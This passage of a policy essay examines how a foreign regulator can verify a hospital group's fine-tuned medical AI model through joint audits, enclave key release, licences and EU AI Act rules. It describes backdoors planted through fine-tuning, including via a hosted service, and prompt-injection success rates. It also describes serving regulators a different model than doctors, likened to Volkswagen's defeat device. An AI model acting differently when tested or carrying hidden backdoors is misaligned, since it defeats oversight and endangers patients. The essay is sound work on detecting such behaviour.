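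Private certification is further along, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an auditor can award a certificate without querying the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out the management requirements, including who is responsible for the systems and how the organisation assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited certificate would be useful evidence against carelessness, since it shows that the hospital group has procedures for recording its training runs.

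Governments that test AI models themselves have a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, Germany, Brazil and Israel have their own institutes but are not members.

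The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint tests, but its members have not agreed to accept one another's results. In its account of the second test, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the network warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was safe to release. It finished its first guidance on best practice in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep logs. It is an early and far less specific counterpart to the OECD's test guidelines for chemicals.

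### One model, three laboratories

The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes shows why a loose standard is not enough. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores.

| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after joint debugging | Reading comprehension |
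|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics questions, Singapore at first counted nearly three times as many wrong answers as the United States (10.1% against 3.6%). Chance would explain only about half a percentage point either way. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model write. If these wrong answers had been failures on a safety test, one country might have rejected a model that another approved.

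The American institute's reading score was more than 9 points higher than Britain's because its team wrote more prescriptive instructions and had the model reason step by step. Neither score is wrong, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British one to what it does with basic instructions. B would want to know which score better reflects how a doctor in a hurry would prompt the model.

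For the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes agreed on their prompts for the cybersecurity tests at the start, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said this made review faster. But grading was a problem in the other part of the exercise, which tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated grader and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French.

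Japan's institute analyzed some of these disagreements between human reviewers and automated graders. On one dataset, its reviewers judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, but the automated grader had caught only 52 of them. The grader often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An auditor in country A who relied on such a grader would, in good faith, report fewer than half of the failures.

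Human reviewers were inconsistent too. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed, and one could change their mind on a second reading. Local law also changed what counted as a failure. One prompt tested whether the models respected the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian reviewers considered the prompt invalid there. The safe upper dose of a drug can also differ between countries.

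Audit results can also depend on the language used for testing. In Japan's own runs, attacks that hid instructions in the prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. If A and B speak different languages, country A's auditor needs to run B's questions in B's language and have someone from B grade the answers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office began with identical settings and then varied them one at a time. The two models tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model solved 39 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. Two laboratories that tried each task once would therefore have disagreed about many of them, even if neither had made a mistake.

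The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that making the output more random hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models' results. This is probably a slip. A reader with the full report can catch it, but a regulator that received only a summary from country A could not catch a similar mistake.

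According to the same summary, faults in the test environment were found in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed. A model may therefore sometimes look safe or incapable because the test was broken.

### Arguments for and against relying on country A

The strongest reason to recognize another country's audit is that that country's authority can lawfully send its own staff where the law keeps foreign inspectors out.

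Without recognition, many governments would have no audit at all. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Britain's institute was the only non-American body given access to evaluate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and that it published its evaluation within a week. Governments without access relied on the British findings by choice, under no agreement, and recognition may well develop this way.

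The same article warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. Repeating every test in every country would also take up the time of scarce evaluators, who could be examining untested models instead.

The main objection is that recognition replaces trust in the host with trust in an authority that may not be independent of the host. Country A's auditor may answer to the health ministry that owns the hospitals, or to a government that wants the model to sell well abroad. Where the state fine-tunes the model, as in a defence ministry, it employs both the auditor and the people being audited.

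If B recognises several countries' auditors, a group with a weak model can also do its fine-tuning wherever the auditor is most lenient, so B's standard will in effect be the lowest one it recognises.

A local auditor may also lack the means to act independently, even if nobody pressures it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya designed new fraud tasks and tools for the third test, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Canada is wealthy, so national wealth does not explain the division. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint test.

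If B recognized A's audits, it would be relying on A's auditor to run tests alone. An institute that has only translated questions and graded answers for others has not yet shown that it can run tests alone. If it borrows the hospital group's computers, the group could cut off a test that is going badly.

On balance, country B should accept test results and inspection findings from country A but decide for itself whether to approve the model. This gives B most of the benefit of local access while limiting what a lenient auditor can do. Accepting a bare certificate or A's regime as a whole would be reasonable only after several years of joint checks that turned up no serious surprises. For a state's own military models, outside recognition is worth little unless the two states are allies with other ways of checking each other.

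### What country B should ask of country A's auditor

The first requirement is independence that B can verify from documents. Neither the hospital group nor the ministry that runs or promotes it should appoint, pay or be able to dismiss the auditor. The auditor needs its own computers. It also needs standing legal permission to send its findings abroad, including unfavorable ones, because a government that approves each report separately can hold back the ones it dislikes.

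The agreement should then require the auditor to check everything a visiting team would check in an on-premises audit. After each audit, B should receive the full report, including the settings, scoring code and individual grades, with patient details removed. The raw answers should stay in an archive in A, as good laboratory practice would require.

Before relying on any of this, B can compare the two laboratories by having both test the same public model, such as the hospital group's base model, on the same 1,000 questions. If the true failure rate is 5%, sampling error should seldom separate their results by more than about 2 percentage points. A larger gap means their methods differ, and they should find out why before either tests the hospital model. Country A's auditor should keep testing the public model in later rounds so that B can see whether the auditor's method has changed.

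B and A's auditor should each write some of the test questions and keep them secret from the group. A's auditor could still pass the questions on. To detect this, B can hold back half of its own questions until the day of the test, choosing them at random so that the two halves are equally hard on average. Suppose the model fails 8% of 500 fresh questions but only 4% of 500 that the auditor has held for months. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so B would have good reason to suspect a leak. If the test runs in an enclave, attestation can also let B confirm remotely that the auditor used the agreed program.

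Planted backdoors can test a foreign auditor, just as they can test a resident reviewer. Because the base model is public, B can fine-tune twenty copies on invented letters, plant a backdoor in ten, and send all twenty to A without saying which are which. An auditor that finds all ten, with few false alarms, probably detects at least 74% of backdoors of that kind (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test doesn't measure how well the auditor detects other kinds, so B should vary the kinds it plants from year to year.

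Joint audits can show what these exercises cannot, such as whether the auditor asks awkward questions or accepts the first answer. The first audit should be joint, and B should then be able to join one a year at short notice, on a version it chooses. If the law bars B's staff from seeing patient records, they can leave the room while the other auditors read them and attend everything else. If it bars B's staff from the building, inspectors from a third country that A does admit could take their place, much as members of the Common Criteria arrangement assess one another.

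A's auditor should report any danger to patients within a day. B should be able to stop accepting new versions as soon as it finds a leaked question or a blocked inspection. Doctors could keep using the last approved version for a fixed period, unless that version endangers patients.

Country A will probably want the same rights over B's auditor. B should grant them, partly because it will find it hard to insist on watching A's inspectors if it refuses to let A watch its own.

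## Conditions that developers, buyers and regulators outside can impose

Country A may have no auditor that country B can rely on, or it may refuse to let B's regulator watch its inspectors work. But the hospital group still wants base models to fine-tune and customers for the result from outside A, so developers there can attach conditions to their models, and buyers and regulators can attach them to purchases and approvals.

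### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

In hosted fine-tuning, the host uploads its training examples to the developer. The developer trains the model on its own servers and lets the host use the result over a network. Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can read every training example, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, and switch it off later.

Microsoft described such checks on its Azure cloud service in March 2025. Azure automatically screens the training data for violence, hate, self-harm and other harmful content, and the fine-tuning job fails if the content is too severe. After training, Azure tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

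A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can examine more evidence than almost any outside auditor, including the training data. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught far more attacks when it could also read the training data. But screening is far from reliable. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own hosted service.

The standards can also be hard for customers to follow. In a forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its moderation tool had flagged nothing. In another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed even though an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem.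 These are individual complaints, but a regulator that relied on a developer's safety test would want to know what the test consisted of when the model passed.

The hospital group could use a hosted service only if the developer had servers in country A and the law let the developer handle patient records. A defence ministry would need the same service inside its classified network.

### Encrypted weights and a conditional key

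A developer can also send the host its weights in encrypted form and control who gets the key. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the process. The developer lists the hashes of the software it approves. The host starts that software in an enclave on its own premises, and the chip signs an attestation. A key-release authority compares the attestation with the developer's list and, if they match, sends the key to the enclave. The weights are readable only inside the enclave, so the host's administrators can run the model but not copy it.

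Nvidia describes this arrangement for running a model. To cover fine-tuning, the approved software would also have to train the model and encrypt the new weights before saving them. The developer could then withhold the key to the tuned model until the enclave had signed an acceptable safety score. If keys expired after a month, the group would need a new score for each retrained version.

The developer would learn which software the group was running and when it asked for a key, but it would not see the letters or the doctors' questions. However, Nvidia warns that the arrangement does not protect against a malicious program supplied by the developer. Blocking all of the enclave's network connections except the key exchange would reduce that risk.

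Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, which the group could carry out on its own machine. If one such attack extracts the base weights, the group can fine-tune them as often as it likes without asking for another key.

### Licences and open weights

The hospital group downloaded an open-weight model, so the model's developer cannot screen the letters, withhold a key or switch anything off. The developer can impose conditions only through the licence.

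European law gives developers a reason to keep licences permissive. The EU AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer loses the exemption if its licence allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on giving doses without an independent test might qualify as such a term, but a rule that everyone who modifies the model must submit to an audit probably would not.

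Licence terms are hard to enforce in a closed jurisdiction. The developer has to discover a breach and then bring a case, perhaps in the host's own courts. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from a military academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the weights back.

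Open weights help an independent auditor, who can compare the hospital model with its public base. If the base were secret, the regulator would need the developer's cooperation, and the developer may not want to embarrass a customer. Government customers may also not want the developer to enforce limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### Refusing the model, or testing it at the border

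Country B's regulator can refuse an untested model without having any power over country A. It can make approval depend on an enclave score, a training record or an audit report, and a group that supplies none of these cannot sell to B's hospitals. The hospitals can write similar conditions into their contracts without waiting for a new law. A single hospital has little bargaining power, so hospitals would do better to buy jointly.

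If the model is better than what doctors in B use now, refusing to approve it would keep a better tool from them. The regulator could approve it for drafting summaries, which a doctor checks anyway, and withhold approval for advice on doses until the evidence improves.

The regulator can also test whatever the group sends across the border. If the group sends the weights, B can run a strong test of the file it receives, asking the model as many questions as B likes on its own machines and comparing the weights with those of the base model.

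Testing the exported model reveals much less about the model the group uses at home. The group may have good reasons to export a different version. It might train one without the most sensitive letters so that the weights can lawfully leave the country, or adapt the drug names and guidelines to country B. Results from A's wards would then be weak evidence about the exported version, even if doctors there had used their own for years without trouble. B's tests, in turn, would not show whether patients in A were safe. The gap matters most for military models. The Soviet Union exported T-72 tanks with weaker armour than its own army's, so a buyer who tested one would have learned little about the armour of the tanks it might have to fight.

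If the group keeps the weights and sells access over a network, its servers could give the regulator one model and doctors another. Similarly, until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving.

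The equivalent for the hospital model is to send test questions from ordinary ward accounts, at random times and in the format of real notes. Suppose the version shown to the regulator fails 1% of questions and the doctors' version fails 5%. With 500 questions sent to each, there would be about 5 failures from the regulator's account and about 25 from the ward accounts, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

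### Incident reports and updates

Country B can require the group to report dangerous answers wherever they happen. Reports from country A are especially useful because doctors there may use each version first. But the group can hide those reports, so the regulator should also collect reports directly from doctors in B.

Doctors are unlikely to report most of what goes wrong. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Suppose the group releases each new version to 5% of B's wards for a week before the rest get it. If B's doctors ask 20,000 questions a day, those wards will receive 7,000 answers that week. A dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about seven times. If doctors have a 6% chance of reporting each one, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%. A trial release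 therefore needs reviewers who read a sample of the answers, instead of relying on complaints.

Every update should require a new test but need not restart the approval process. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan in advance listing the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. B could approve monthly retraining on new discharge letters under such a plan, with a pass mark for each version, and require a new application if the group changed the base model or added another kind of data.

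In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent incidents: how many had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The reporting duty applies to a model's "provider", so it covers an organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model only if that organisation becomes a provider too.

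### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Suppose country B is in the EU and country A is not. Under Article 2, the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The hospital group's location therefore doesn't exempt it.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests treating a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

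A new provider has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

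A developer can also shift these duties through its licence. If the licence clearly excludes the EU market and the hospital group still builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats the group as the model's provider, regardless of how much fine-tuning it did. The group might then have to document a base model that it did not train.

Responsibility for hosted fine-tuning is less clear. The Commission would decide case by case whether the developer or its customer had modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers may therefore remain responsible for the changes its customers' training makes to them.

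### A fine-tune 50,000 times below the line

Suppose the group's base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for an open model of its size. At 6 operations per weight for each token, the original training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The group makes two passes through 50,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all:

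6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The fine-tuning therefore uses 50,000 times less compute than the threshold. Training a LoRA adapter would use even less, because the computer can skip calculating updates for the frozen weights. Even if the group's monthly runs were counted together, they would take more than 4,000 years to reach the threshold.

The European Commission provides fallback thresholds for anyone who modifies a model and does not know, and cannot estimate, how much computation went into training the original. The table shows how much text the group would have to train on to reach each threshold.

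| Threshold | Operations | Training text needed | Distance above the group's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens | 50,000 times |
| Fallback for ordinary general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion tokens | About 800 times |
| Fallback for models with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion tokens | About 79,000 times |

The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the main threshold depends only on the relative amounts of training text. To reach it, the group would have to train on a third as much text as the original developer did, or about 5 billion discharge letters.

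Fine-tuning can change a model's safety with far less text than it takes to reach a compute threshold. Ten harmful examples were enough in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and 100 ordinary ones were enough in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. A compute threshold identifies people who have trained a model on a great deal of new material, but it is almost no help in judging whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

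The Commission's approach has practical advantages, since compute is easy to estimate before training begins and a low threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of small organisations whose changes are harmless. The Commission also calls its criterion indicative and forward-looking, so it could still argue that a smaller run had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But a host planning an ordinary fine-tune would reasonably conclude that it was exempt.

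A change in behaviour would be a better trigger for safety duties than a compute threshold. Everyone who sells a fine-tuned model could run a short standard test on it and the original model, and face further duties if refusals fell by more than an agreed amount. Deceptive hosts could cheat on the test, and it would not detect backdoors, but it would detect accidental damage that a compute threshold misses.

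### What the Commission can inspect

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under Article 93 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*), it can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

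*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission unusually broad access for evaluations. The Commission can request the weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can have the provider switch off logging so that the provider does not see the test questions. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

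These are close to the terms an auditor of the hospital model would want, but they apply only to providers of general-purpose models. The group is far below the one-third threshold, so the Commission could probably demand this access from the base model's developer but not from the group.

The hospital's product falls under other rules. Because it advises on doses, it would probably count as a medical device and therefore as a high-risk AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention monthly retraining. European medical-device law applies in the meantime.

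The same amendments let the AI Office inspect some AI systems on site, but only at premises in the EU, so inspectors could not use these powers to enter a data centre in country A. The amendments also leave medical devices to national authorities instead of the office. They did not suspend or delay the existing duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

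Enforcement has begun with formal requests for information, the first of which the AI Office sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, an open letter summarised by Uuk urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories objected that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much compute a provider has used.

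### The objection from dependence

A host can reasonably object that conditions imposed from outside make its hospitals depend on a foreign company and on the government that company answers to. If the developer holds the key, a trade dispute or a commercial decision in another country could stop a model that doctors use every day.

OpenAI's customers have had a mild version of this experience. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company closed hosted fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. Tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. In April, OpenAI announced that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models would shut down on 23 October, and recommended newer base models as replacements. A hospital using one of these models would have had six months to fine-tune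 another and repeat every safety test. OpenAI normally gives at least that much notice for generally available models, but reserves the right to give less for safety or legal reasons.

Some of this risk is avoidable. A neutral body could hold a copy of the key and release it if the developer shut down or broke the contract. The developer could also agree that its conditions apply only to new versions, so a dispute would not stop the version already in use.

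The group could also keep a second model ready, fine-tuned from another developer's base model. Fine-tuning one of the same size on the same letters would take only about 29 GPU-hours. Testing both models every month would cost far more than training them, but having a second model would make the group much harder to pressure.

These precautions would not satisfy a defence ministry that fears a foreign key might stop working in a war. It will prefer open weights or a domestic model, which leave a foreign developer with no technical control. An ally could still demand evidence before connecting its systems to the ministry's model.

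The objection is much weaker against conditions on sales. If B refuses the hospital model, the group loses customers abroad, but its doctors can keep using the model at home. If B accepts it, B's hospitals would depend on a supplier in country A, so B has its own reasons to insist on a local copy of the weights and a replacement it has already tested.
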